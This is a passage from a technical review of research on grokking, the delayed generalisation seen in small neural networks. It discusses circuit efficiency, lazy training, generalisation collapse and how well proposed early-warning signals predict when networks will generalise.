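This number is the critical dimension. It is small when the groups are so well separated that even a crude projection keeps them apart.

In every combination of task and network, the critical dimension was already falling before test accuracy began to rise. About 20–80% of its total fall came before that point when the researchers measured it on training inputs, and about 5–50% when they measured it on test inputs. The test-input figures matter more, because a network can separate its training examples by memorising them. These figures support the weak reading, on which part of the algorithm forms during the plateau, but fit the strong reading poorly,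 because at least half of the fall came after test accuracy began to rise.

The output layer, meanwhile, worked better for the training set than for the test set. The researchers measured how closely similarities between features matched similarities between labels, which indicates how much an update to the output layer can help. During the plateau, the match was much closer for training inputs than for test inputs, and the gap closed as the network generalised. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs that didn't grok.

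A delayed rise in test accuracy doesn't always follow hidden progress, though. The same paper re-examined a known example of grokking on handwritten digits, in which the network was trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and its starting weights were multiplied by more than four. The features got worse before test accuracy rose. A newly fitted output layer became less accurate, and the critical dimension went up. With the full training set and normal starting weights, the delay and the deterioration disappeared.

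### Circuit efficiency

The most influential explanation of the lag is that the network has two ways of fitting the training data, a memorising component and a generalising circuit, and slowly shifts from the first to the second. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) note that both add to the logits, and that on training pairs both raise the correct answer's logit. Weight decay favours whichever produces a given logit with smaller weights, which they call the more efficient one.

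Suppose that each unit of logit requires weights of norm 1 in the generalising circuit but norm 2 in the memorising component, and that the memorising component supports a wrong answer on test pairs. Every mixture below gives the right answer a logit of 10 on the training pairs, so training loss is the same in every row.

| Logit from generalising circuit | Logit from memorising component | Sum of squared weights | Margin on test pairs |
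|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 | −10 |
| 2 | 8 | 260 | −6 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Weight decay moves the network down the table to the fourth row, where the sum of squared weights is lowest. If all test pairs were alike, test accuracy would stay at zero until the two contributions were equal and then jump to 100%. At that point the generalising circuit would have five eighths of its final strength. In a real network, some test pairs get less interference than others, so their margins turn positive earlier and accuracy rises gradually.

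On this account, an early gain in accuracy can be a sign of the generalising circuit, which is still growing at that point. Its growth and the memorising component's decline are parts of the same shift, so the rise in accuracy cannot be credited to only one of them.

The mixture in the fourth row depends on the assumption that logits grow in proportion to the weights. If they grow with the square of the weights or faster, the solution with the lowest total loss uses only one of the mixture's two components. Varma and colleagues prove that either outcome is possible in their simplified model.

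One simulation modelled grokking with two lookup tables, one right everywhere and one right only on the training set, and training could adjust the strength of each. Grokking needed the generalising table to be both more efficient and slower to learn. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. In the run that grokked, the generalising table hardly grew until about step 2,500, so it was not already complete and hidden while test loss stayed high.

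### Evidence for the competition

Memorising should take more storage with each new training example, whereas a rule covers new examples without extra storage. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers modulo 113. They trained networks on random answers to isolate memorising. To isolate the rule, they used large training sets and kept only networks whose logits came almost entirely from waves. The memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit as the training set grew, while the networks using the rule did not. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights for the same logit than networks that used the rule.

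If memorising requires larger weights as the training set grows and generalising does not, there should be a critical training-set size below which memorising requires the smaller weights. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if they continued its training on a small enough part of the table. It did, and test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero. As they had also predicted, the switch happened at about the same size whatever the strength of weight decay. They call this result ungrokking. It is hard to explain if a network that has learned the rule simply keeps it, because every example in the smaller training set was still consistent with the rule.

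Near the critical training-set size, memorizing and generalizing should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or about 12–16% of the table. At least six of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking, a delayed rise to an accuracy well short of 100%. Their main example stopped near 83%. Mirror pairs alone would give at most about 17% with so little training data, so this network must have learned a good deal about addition.

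Semi-grokking makes it less certain that a partial gain in test accuracy will become a complete one. Many of the other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or went through several plateaus, before they generalised fully. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with longer training, so 83% may not have been a permanent limit. Even so, a large gain in accuracy could come millions of epochs before full generalisation.

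### Grokking without weight decay

The main problem for this account is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay.

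Studies that track the size of the weights seem to disagree. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 20 runs, of which 14 had a real delay. In all 14, the weight norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised the training data, with a median of 0.42 times the earlier value. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports modular arithmetic networks that generalised without weight decay and ended with larger weights than they started with.

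These two findings are compatible because they compare different moments. A network's weights can grow while it memorises and then shrink, yet still end up larger than at the start. Efficiency also refers to weight size per unit of logit, and without weight decay the logits can keep growing. Kumar and colleagues, who distinguished grokking in loss from grokking in accuracy, provide a stronger counterexample. In their modulo 23 run, also without weight decay, the weight norm rose during training. They used squared-error loss, which doesn't reward ever larger outputs, so growing confidence is a less likely explanation. A falling weight norm is evidently common in grokking but not necessary for it.

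### A late start for the features

Kumar and colleagues argue that the delay occurs because a network first fits the training data with features that hardly differ from its random starting ones, and only later learns features that suit the task. Researchers call the first mode of training lazy and the second rich.

In lazy training, the weights move so little that the output is close to a linear function of them:

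$$f(w) \approx f(w_0) + \nabla f(w_0) \cdot (w - w_0),$$

where w₀ stands for the starting weights. One way to make a network lazy is to multiply its output by a large number α. If α is 100, the weights have to move only a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the network can fit its training data before its features have changed much.

Kumar and colleagues varied α while keeping the size of the starting weights fixed. In the type of one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, a small α eliminated grokking and a large α lengthened the delay. The same happened on handwritten digits. This is good evidence that the speed of feature learning affects the delay. That effect could also explain why large starting weights tend to produce grokking, since they also make training lazier.

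Besides lazy training, grokking requires starting features that suit the task badly and a training set that is too small for fixed features but large enough for learned ones. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a regression task where the target depends on the square of a D-dimensional input's component along one direction. A network needs roughly D² examples with fixed features but only about D with learned ones. For D = 100, grokking is therefore possible over a wide range between hundreds and thousands of examples. In their runs, the network first used linear functions to fit the target, which made test loss rise. Its weights began to turn towards the right direction only after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs.

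Modular addition fits this explanation well. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that certain methods with fixed features need a constant fraction of the table to reach a low squared error. The proof relies on the network initially treating the numbers as interchangeable symbols. Its fixed features therefore have to work equally well for every renaming of the numbers, and a limited training set can't provide enough combinations of those features. Mohamadi and colleagues also measured the features' similarity structure in two-layer networks. It hardly changed before the networks fitted their training data and changed drastically afterwards. Smaller starting weights reduced the delay and could remove it.

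### How much does a lazy network learn early?

Under a strict version of the lazy account, a network that has just fitted its training data has learned nothing about the final algorithm. Mirror pairs could still raise its test accuracy above chance, but this early gain would be unrelated to the algorithm, and the argument depends on the two being related.

The strict version looks too strong, because Swaroop found usable wave structure in networks that had only just fitted their training data. *Two Speeds of Learning* also argues against it, noting that the critical dimension falls before test accuracy rises. But the lazy account should predict the same fall if features start to change soon after the network fits its training data, since they then have the whole plateau in which to improve. Only improvement before the network fits its training data counts against the account, and the 5–50%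 figure combines the periods before and after.

Even that early improvement need not contradict Mohamadi and colleagues' measurements. They measured how much the features changed overall, and a small overall change can still matter if it is in a useful direction.

The lazy account and the efficiency account are also partly compatible, since the first concerns when useful features begin to form and the second concerns why the network moves towards them once it already fits the data. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that weight decay may push a network out of lazy training. In a moderate version of either account, the algorithm is partly built for most of the plateau.

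Neither account covers every case of delayed generalisation. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can occur in ridge regression, a linear method with fixed features. Their model fits its training data early, generalises badly for a long time and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error. They also showed that training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. Because the features are fixed, the delay in this model must come from something other than slow feature learning.

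### A slowly shrinking weight

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, work out an example with two weights. The sign of the first input feature always gives the right label. The second feature is irrelevant and has a small variance ε. The training points all lie far from the true boundary, so a tilted boundary can separate them perfectly. The test points are those a boundary tilted by a fixed angle would misclassify.

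The weight on the first feature settles within a few steps. The weight on the second feature should go to zero, but a feature that barely varies produces only a tiny gradient. At learning rate η, each step multiplies this weight by

$$1 - \eta\varepsilon .$$

The boundary stays tilted until the second weight is small enough relative to the first. Until then, every test point is on the wrong side, so test error is 100%. After that, the error falls roughly in proportion to the second weight.

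Suppose the second weight starts at 1, shrinks by 0.1% per step and has to fall to 0.1. This takes k steps, where 0.999^k = 0.1, so k = ln(0.1)/ln(0.999), or about 2,300.

| Step | Second weight | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 0% |
| 2,300 | 0.10 | about to rise |
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 93% |

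The second weight shrinks by the same proportion at every step, both before and after step 2,300, and it has lost 90% of its starting value before test accuracy changes. The delay also grows with the logarithm of that starting value. A second weight that started at 10 would take about 4,600 steps to reach 0.1, and one that started below 0.1 would cause no plateau.

The strong reading is clearly true here. The useful weight is in place almost from the start, and accuracy rises only because the useless weight shrinks. But as in Gning and Dohmatob's model, the input already contains the useful feature, so the model doesn't have to build it. The test set also exaggerates the effect because it leaves out all the easy points. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob find a plateau of the same order of length when the training and test data have the same distribution.

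When each gradient was rescaled so that training moved equally fast in all directions, the two-weight model generalised after a few steps, and networks learning modular addition did so after a few epochs. This suggests that unequal speeds cause much of the delay in ordinary training.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used almost the same rescaling in their hidden layers, yet their modulo 31 networks lagged behind the refit by thousands of updates, probably because those networks began with very large first-layer weights. Weight decay removed only 0.045% of each weight per update, so without other changes a weight would take about 1,500 updates to halve. Rescaling the gradients can't speed up this shrinkage, because weight decay acts separately from them. The gradual decay of large initial weights would also explain why the part of the features unrelated to addition shrank so much over the window.

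The weight norms in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* are also consistent with this explanation. Networks whose norm fell faster generalised earlier, but the norm at the time of memorisation did not predict when a network would generalise. In the two-weight model, the wait depends only logarithmically on the starting size, so 14 runs could easily have missed its effect. The paper conjectures that generalisation happens when the norm falls to 0.3–0.5 of its value at memorisation. A quarter of the runs generalised at ratios above about 0.54, so any threshold isn't very sharp.

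### Learning the feature and reaching the accuracy

In the two-weight model, the useful part is learned almost at once. Gning and Dohmatob analyse a case in which it also takes time, and they treat fitting the training data, learning the core feature and reaching a given test accuracy as separate events. Their model has n training examples and d noise features, with d smaller than n. The noise weights soon settle at a length of about

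$$(1 - \theta)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-d}},$$

where θ is the strength of the core feature, as before. The noise weights fit whatever the core feature doesn't yet explain, so they shrink as θ approaches 1. Putting this length into the earlier formula for test accuracy gives the following values for 400 training examples. Chance is 50%, because there are only two labels.

| Core feature learned (θ) | Test accuracy with 360 noise features | Test accuracy with 395 noise features |
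|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 50% |
| 30% | 56% | 52% |
| 50% | 63% | 54% |
| 70% | 78% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 84% |

At a test accuracy of about 55%, the model has learned a little under 30% of the core feature in one case and a little over 50% in the other. An early gain in this model does come from the right feature, as premise 3 requires. But its size is a poor measure of how much of that feature the model has learned, unless one also knows how much noise there is.

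The number of noise features also affects the timing. The time to learn the core feature is proportional to n/(n − d), so it is eight times as long with 395 noise features as with 360. With 395, the noise weights are also about nine times the shortfall in θ, so even a small shortfall lowers accuracy a lot. To reach 95% accuracy, θ has to be about 0.94 with 395 noise features but only 0.83 with 360.

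Gning and Dohmatob prove that this kind of grokking doesn't need weight decay. Too much weight decay can prevent the final rise in accuracy, because it stops θ short of 1. If θ stopped at 0.9 with 395 noise features, accuracy would stay at about 84% however long training continued. Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking example reaches a similar accuracy, but for a different reason. Here the useful feature is nearly complete and a small amount of leftover noise holds accuracy down, while in a semi-grokked network the generalising circuit and the memorising component may be about equally strong. Telling the two cases apart would require measuring the two contributions to the logits separately.

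## Cases where progress measures mislead or come too late

An internal measure is good evidence of a forming algorithm only if it behaves differently in networks that never generalise. Most of the measurements described so far come from runs that grokked, so they can't show such a difference. Tian and colleagues provide a comparison by changing which sums the network saw while keeping the task, the network and the number of training examples the same.

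### Fourier structure without generalisation

Tian and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. It grokked when that half was chosen at random. They then put both members of every mirror pair on the same side of the split and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and different splits. Validation accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 epochs, and validation loss did not fall.

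Two signs that researchers associate with grokking appeared anyway. The training loss had brief spikes, known as slingshots, and earlier work had reported that grokking happens almost only near the onset of such spikes. The connections from hidden neurons to logits had also become slightly stronger at some frequencies than at others. Used as a progress measure, this unevenness would have shown slight progress in a network that was getting no better at unseen sums.

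The networks probably failed because they saw too few distinct sums. There are 4,753 distinct sums modulo 97, counting a + b and b + a as one. A random half of the table includes about 75% of these in at least one order, while the half that keeps a + b and b + a together includes only 50%.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Tian and colleagues saw no complete grokking when they kept 70% of mirror pairs together, but it returned at 60%. By their figures, this change raised the share of distinct sums in the training set from 65% to 68%, though a direct count gives nearly 70% for the second. With ordinary random splits, grokking appeared when the training set grew from 40% to 45% of the table, which raised the same share from 64% to 70%. The two thresholds are therefore nearly the same. The mirror-preserving half contains only about as many distinct sums as a random 30% of the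 table.

However, the threshold isn't universal. In one task, Lin and Wang kept only one order of each pair modulo 67 and trained on just 25% of the resulting sums, and all 16 networks generalised. Those networks had strong weight decay, while Tian and colleagues used none. Power and colleagues' division run, also without weight decay, needed close to 1,000,000 steps to generalise, but the mirror-preserving runs lasted only 150,000 steps, at one step per epoch. Some of the networks in those shorter runs might have generalised eventually, in which case the Fourier signal was very early rather than false.

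Another possible objection is that the signal was much weaker than in the network that grokked, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. This objection has some merit, because even with random weights in a network of this size, the strongest of the 48 frequencies would typically be about a fifth above the average. Tian and colleagues compared plots by eye and gave no figure for the unevenness, so what they saw may not have been much greater than that.

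A fair test of an early warning would compare successful and unsuccessful runs at the same epoch, using a threshold fixed beforehand. A finished network is the wrong comparison because the signal is also weak during the plateau of networks that do grok. In 575-lab's modulo 113 run, each of the four final frequencies held only 2–5% of the embedding's variance at epoch 1,000, compared with 1.8% if the variance had been spread evenly across all frequencies.

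The experiment also provides little evidence about restricted and excluded loss, which Tian and colleagues did not compute. In Nanda and colleagues' run without weight decay, which also failed to grok, excluded loss correctly showed no progress.

Spectral entropy has also given false positives. It is high when variance is spread over many directions and low when a few dominate. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), it collapsed in fully connected networks without triggering grokking.

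### Parity matching

A measure can also change too late to be useful. In Lin and Wang's main task, the network has to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The right answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid. The network has four hidden layers and trains on only 267 of the 2,304 pairs. Only 177 of 1,000 runs reached 95% test accuracy, and 105 of those had a long plateau followed by a fairly sharp rise.

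Lin and Wang applied the standard progress measures to four of these 105 runs. Restricted loss, computed here from only the checkerboard part of the output, stayed near chance level for more than 5,000 epochs, almost the whole plateau, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. They measured every 25 epochs, so the lead was about two measurements.

The other measures did no better. Excluded loss rose only near generalisation. Feature amplification, measured as the checkerboard's share of the activity in the last hidden layer, stayed near zero until test loss fell. The total distance the weights had moved levelled off early in training.

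The long lead that restricted loss had in Nanda and colleagues' modulo 113 run therefore doesn't guarantee a useful lead on another task.

These flat curves don't prove that nothing was forming. If the checkerboard adds s to the logit in favour of the right answer, restricted loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-s}).$$

Suppose that s doubles every 50 epochs. Five hundred epochs before s reaches 1, it is 0.001, and restricted loss is 0.6927 instead of the chance value of 0.6931. Nobody could see that difference on an ordinary plot, although s would have been doubling at a constant rate all along. Plotting s on a logarithmic scale would show this growth.

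The feature measure may also miss an intermediate step. To decide whether two parities match, a network would naturally compute each number's parity first. Lin and Wang report only the combined pattern in the fourth layer, so the separate parities could have formed in earlier layers without affecting the published curves.

### Weight-decay pulses

Lin and Wang found a much earlier change by disturbing the training and watching what happened afterwards:

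1. They saved the full training state at some point in the plateau.
2. They restarted from it with slightly higher or lower weight decay for 500 epochs.
3. They restored the usual weight decay and continued training.
4. They recorded how much earlier or later the network reached a given test accuracy than the undisturbed run.

For parity matching, these pulses changed weight decay by 1–5% of its usual value. By itself, the largest increase would shrink every weight by an extra 12% over the 500 epochs. In the main example, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. Lin and Wang started pulses at 331 points between those epochs, with ten doses at each point, which made 3,310 continuations of a single run.

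Before about epoch 5,000, the effects of the weight-decay pulses had no stable order. A small increase in weight decay could bring generalisation forward by more than a large one, or could delay it. From about epoch 5,000–5,500, larger increases made the network generalise earlier, and larger decreases made it generalise later. This ordering appeared about 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy, while test accuracy was still at chance.

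The same ordering appeared before generalisation across 30 parity-matching runs, and also in sparse parity and modular addition. In the parity-matching runs, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the time of fitting, so a slow drift in size doesn't explain the change.

Lin and Wang also checked whether the pulses changed which solution the network reached. They took the disturbed and undisturbed networks when each first reached 95% test accuracy, mixed their weights in different proportions, and measured the test loss of each mixture. After early pulses, some mixtures had much higher loss than either network, which suggests that the two had reached separate solutions. After late pulses, this increase in loss almost disappeared. A late pulse therefore changed when the network generalised but had little effect on which solution it reached.

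Lin and Wang call this canalization, after Conrad Waddington's picture of a developing cell as a ball rolling down a valley that gets deeper and narrower. The image fits parity matching better than modular addition, where the barriers were low well before the doses became ordered.

#### A learned algorithm or a settled course?

The pulses are better evidence that the network's course was settled than that it had learned the algorithm. At epoch 5,500, restricted loss was still near chance and the combined pattern was almost absent from the last layer. A network's course can be settled long before most of the learning has happened, as in Barak and colleagues' simplified parity network.

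The ordering doesn't rule out a finished algorithm either. In Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's two-weight model, accuracy stays low only until the useless weight shrinks enough. With the numbers used earlier, removing an extra 12% of the useless weight at any time before the rise would make accuracy rise about 125 steps sooner, and removing less would have a proportionally smaller effect. The doses would be in perfect order because the algorithm was already complete and there was only noise left to remove.

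The early unpredictability is more informative. If the network had learned the full algorithm by epoch 375 and noise was only masking it, extra weight decay should have helped from then on. Instead, changes as small as 1% shifted the timing of grokking unpredictably for thousands of epochs. This counts against the strong reading, that the algorithm was already complete, on this task and at least for the first half of the plateau.

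The lead of 4,000 epochs is also available only in hindsight, because a researcher has to train each disturbed copy until it generalises to find out whether the doses are in order. Lin and Wang applied pulses only to runs that would generalise anyway, so the method could not have given a false alarm. When they repeated the experiment with a different penalty on the weights, the direction of the effect was clear before generalisation, but a clear ordering by dose appeared only close to it.

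### Rank that falls after generalisation

Some measures settle only after the network can already do the task. Khanh (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examined effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the embedding uses. If sᵢ is the share of the embedding's variance in direction i, the effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i s_i \log s_i\right).$$

An embedding whose variance is spread evenly over eight directions has an effective rank of 8. A network that adds with four equally strong frequencies would have this rank, because each frequency needs a cosine and a sine. A falling rank therefore looks like a sign that the embedding is settling on a few frequencies.

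Khanh trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the overall size of the weights at a different fixed value in each group of runs. In the groups that generalised fastest at addition, the effective rank fell from about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% to about 7 at the end of training. Across the groups that generalised fully, the rank at 90% accuracy was typically three to five times the final value.

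The median delay between reaching 90% accuracy and settling near the final rank was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the wait for generalisation. Looser and stricter definitions of "near" gave delays from 10,500 to 25,500 steps.

The rank fell long after these networks were adding correctly, so using that fall to date the algorithm would place the learning too late. Low rank also isn't necessary for high accuracy. In the group with the smallest weights, test accuracy levelled off near 99% while the effective rank stayed above 40. At grokking, that group's rank was 46, close to the next group's 48, which later fell to 12.

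The timing of the fall in rank also depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, a common step that rescales activations, 87% of the fall came before the network reached 90% accuracy. Adding layer normalisation and changing nothing else reduced this to 25%. These runs used few seeds, so the exact shares are uncertain, but layer normalisation can evidently shift most of the fall from before 90% accuracy to after it.

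Even the final value can be misleading. In one group of networks with weak weight decay, the rank was about 22 at grokking and stayed there for a while, then fell to about 4 as the weights roughly doubled in size. A late fall like this would also shift any lead time defined by a curve's halfway point, such as those in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*.

Other measures of the same kind of network change earlier. Khanh cites a study in which a measure of how well the Fourier components were synchronised reached its final level 500–3,000 steps before grokking. A claim that "structure" came before or after generalisation therefore means little unless we know which quantity was measured.

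### When accuracy collapses again

Generalisation may not last. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. With a little weight decay, test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then held steady.

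This collapse differs from Varma and colleagues' ungrokking because the training set stayed the same. Several proposed progress measures failed to reveal it. Activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are nearly inactive, kept rising as it had before generalisation. A sharp fall in absolute weight entropy is supposed to signal generalisation, but one also occurred during the collapse.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found the same pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. In their figures, average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, still far above the chance level of 0.9%, although they write that accuracy returns to chance. They also analysed the Fourier structure of one checkpoint from each phase and found that the network used the same three frequencies (6, 16 and 49) in all of them.

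| | Before generalising | At the peak | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Three frequencies' share of the embedding | 28% | 89% | 12% |
| Amplitude of the main wave in the averaged logits (peak = 1) | 0.65 | 1 | 6.9 |

After the collapse, the last two rows give opposite results. The embedding lost its clean wave structure, so Fourier sparsity would have shown a problem. But all three waves in the logits, averaged over all pairs, were stronger than ever, and they still gave the right answer the highest average score.

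Restricted loss is calculated from little besides these waves, so it would probably have been even lower after the collapse than at the peak, although Prakash and Martin don't report it. If so, the network would have passed the sufficiency test while getting 40% of unseen sums wrong. The errors must come from the rest of the output, which differs from pair to pair and averages out.

The first column supports the weak reading. At 13% test accuracy, the three frequencies already held 28% of the embedding, whereas they would hold about 5% if all frequencies were equally strong. But both this network and the collapsed one have perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy and substantial waves in their logits. From a single checkpoint, it would be easy to mistake a network that had lost its ability to generalise for one about to gain it.

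Prakash and Martin propose a way to tell a network that has not yet generalised from one that generalised and then collapsed. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any pattern but keeps the values, and then look for eigenvalues far larger than random matrix theory predicts. These outliers, which they call correlation traps, can come from a few abnormally large weights. In the transformer, they found none before generalisation or at peak test accuracy, and about five per layer after the collapse.

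*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) adds a third case, a GPT-2-style network that learns to combine facts, in which traps appeared at about the time test loss reached its minimum. Some traps are harmless, so a trap count alone doesn't show that a network has been damaged. The count is zero both during the plateau and at the peak, so it can't show whether an algorithm is forming.

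## How well early signals predict generalisation

An early warning has to work while the run could still fail, so it needs a stricter test than most progress measures have had.

### What a fair test requires

A signal can come before grokking every time and still not predict which networks will generalise. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 180 transformers on modular multiplication and six other operations, such as composing permutations of five objects. All but one grokked, and in all 179 cases training accuracy reached 99% first. On average, this happened even before the internal signal that Sivasankar was testing appeared. But networks that never generalise also fit their training data, so high training accuracy doesn't show which runs will succeed.

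A fair test therefore has to meet these conditions:

1. Researchers choose the measure, its threshold and how often to check it before they see the runs used for scoring.
2. They state the event that the alarm predicts, such as test accuracy reaching 95% and staying there for three evaluations.
3. Lead time runs from the first alarm to that event. A run that generalises before any alarm counts as a miss.
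4. The test includes runs that never generalise, and the false-alarm rate is the share of these that set off the alarm.
5. The signal has to beat the simplest alternative, an alarm that goes off when test accuracy rises above chance.

The second condition matters because the choice of event can change the lead time a lot. Suppose that an alarm goes off at step 6,000 in a run whose test accuracy rises like this:

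| Test accuracy reaches | Step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,500 | −500 |
| 10% | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| 95% | 10,500 | 4,500 |
| 99% | 14,000 | 8,000 |

In the same run, the alarm comes eight times as many steps before 99% test accuracy as before 10%. For addition modulo 113, where chance is 0.9%, using 2% test accuracy as the alarm would have given 500 more steps of warning before every later event.

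Raw test accuracy can also rise in a network that never generalises, because the network can still get a test pair right when its mirror is in the training set. A more elaborate signal therefore has to predict generalisation better than accuracy on only the test pairs whose mirror is not in the training set. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's modulo 61 transformers, accuracy on such pairs typically reached 10% about 3,600 updates before it reached 90%.

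### Signals from the training data

The oldest of these proposals comes from *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, which reported that the training loss oscillated early on in runs that later generalised. To measure the oscillation, the paper took the loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out the slow trend and calculated the variance of what remained. A loss that follows a sine wave, swinging 0.1 on either side of its trend, has a variance of 0.005, and doubling the swing quadruples the variance. The paper then mapped this variance and the validation accuracy after 10,000 steps over a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths, and the two maps looked similar.

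One strength of the grid is that it included runs that did not generalise. But the comparison concerns whether a network will generalise, not when, and it counts every network that generalised as grokking, with or without a delay. It also sets no alarm threshold, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Large learning rates increased the oscillations without leading to grokking, and in Tian and colleagues' mirror-preserving split, the training loss spiked in networks that never generalised. Weak evidence may still be enough for the method's intended purpose, which was to save computing time by ruling out unpromising settings.

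Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of training steps matters. Take two random batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network takes a gradient step on A and then one on B, and another copy takes the two steps in the opposite order. If they end at weights θ_AB and θ_BA, the commutator defect is

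$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert},$$

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting weights and η is the step size. Xu takes the median of five measurements. The alarm goes off when this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training.

Xu tested the alarm on SCAN, where the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and on a task that requires tracking how many brackets are open. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of these and never went off in the twelfth. On the bracket task, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and Xu's table of individual runs shows that the alarm went off before grokking in all 15.

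The length of the lead depends heavily on which event counts as grokking. Across three of Xu's bracket runs with the same learning rate, the average lead is about 4,700 steps if grokking is defined as 98% test accuracy in three consecutive evaluations, but only 800 if it is defined as the first time accuracy reaches 95%.

The alarm also says little about when a network will grok. On SCAN it went off between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Two runs with the same learning rate both set it off at step 1,500, then grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000. Xu fits the SCAN leads with a power law,

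$$\text{lead} = 0.149 \times (\text{grokking step})^{1.18},$$

and suggests that generalisation should follow an alarm within a predictable window. But the formula takes the grokking step as its input, which is what a forecaster wants to find out. It also breaks down for slow runs. Above about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead longer than the whole wait. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, the formula puts the alarm about 25,000 steps before training began.

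Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of them grokked. Xu does not say whether any set off the alarm. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect rose 30–50 times in controls that never grokked, well above the tenfold rise that forms part of the rule.

A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose the network has a single weight w, and the loss on each batch is a parabola with its lowest point at 0 for A and at 1 for B. The defect is then 1/(|w| |w − 1|), however steep the parabolas are. As w falls from 10 to 2, the defect rises from 0.011 to 0.5 because the gradients in the denominator get smaller. Fitting the training data might therefore be enough to raise the defect substantially. The defect may still be connected to the cause of grokking, since disturbances that increased it made networks grok up to about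 50% faster on the bracket task, though they made no difference on modular arithmetic.

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) did count false alarms. They trained a transformer on modular addition and tested an alarm for the point where it reaches 99% test accuracy. They recorded the log probability that the transformer gave the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples. Within each short window of training, they fitted a linear rule for how the distribution of these log probabilities changed from step to step, and measured the rule's error. A large error suggests that the network's outputs are being reorganised. The table shows three versions of the alarm, scored on fresh seeds.

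| Alarm goes off when the error exceeds | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the run's baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Under the middle rule, which Wang and colleagues had fixed as their main one, ten runs set off the alarm. Four of those (40%) grokked, compared with 29% of all runs. The lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule missed every run that grokked. These results are poor, but a rule reported with a lead time and no false-alarm rate could perform just as poorly.

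### Signals that use test data or the task's structure

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how cleanly the network's features separate test inputs with different answers. ILDR is the mean squared distance between the centres of the answer groups, divided by the mean squared distance of inputs from their own group's centre. Golwala predicts generalisation, defined as test accuracy above 95%, when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

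For multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came before grokking with all eight random seeds, by 500 to 1,300 steps (950 on average). The lead varied with the amount of training data, though Golwala ran only one seed for each amount. The alarm came 3,400 steps before grokking with 20% of the table and 500 steps before with 30%, but it came 500 steps after grokking with 40% and coincided with it at 50%. Golwala suggests that when data are plentiful, the features and the answers improve at almost the same time.

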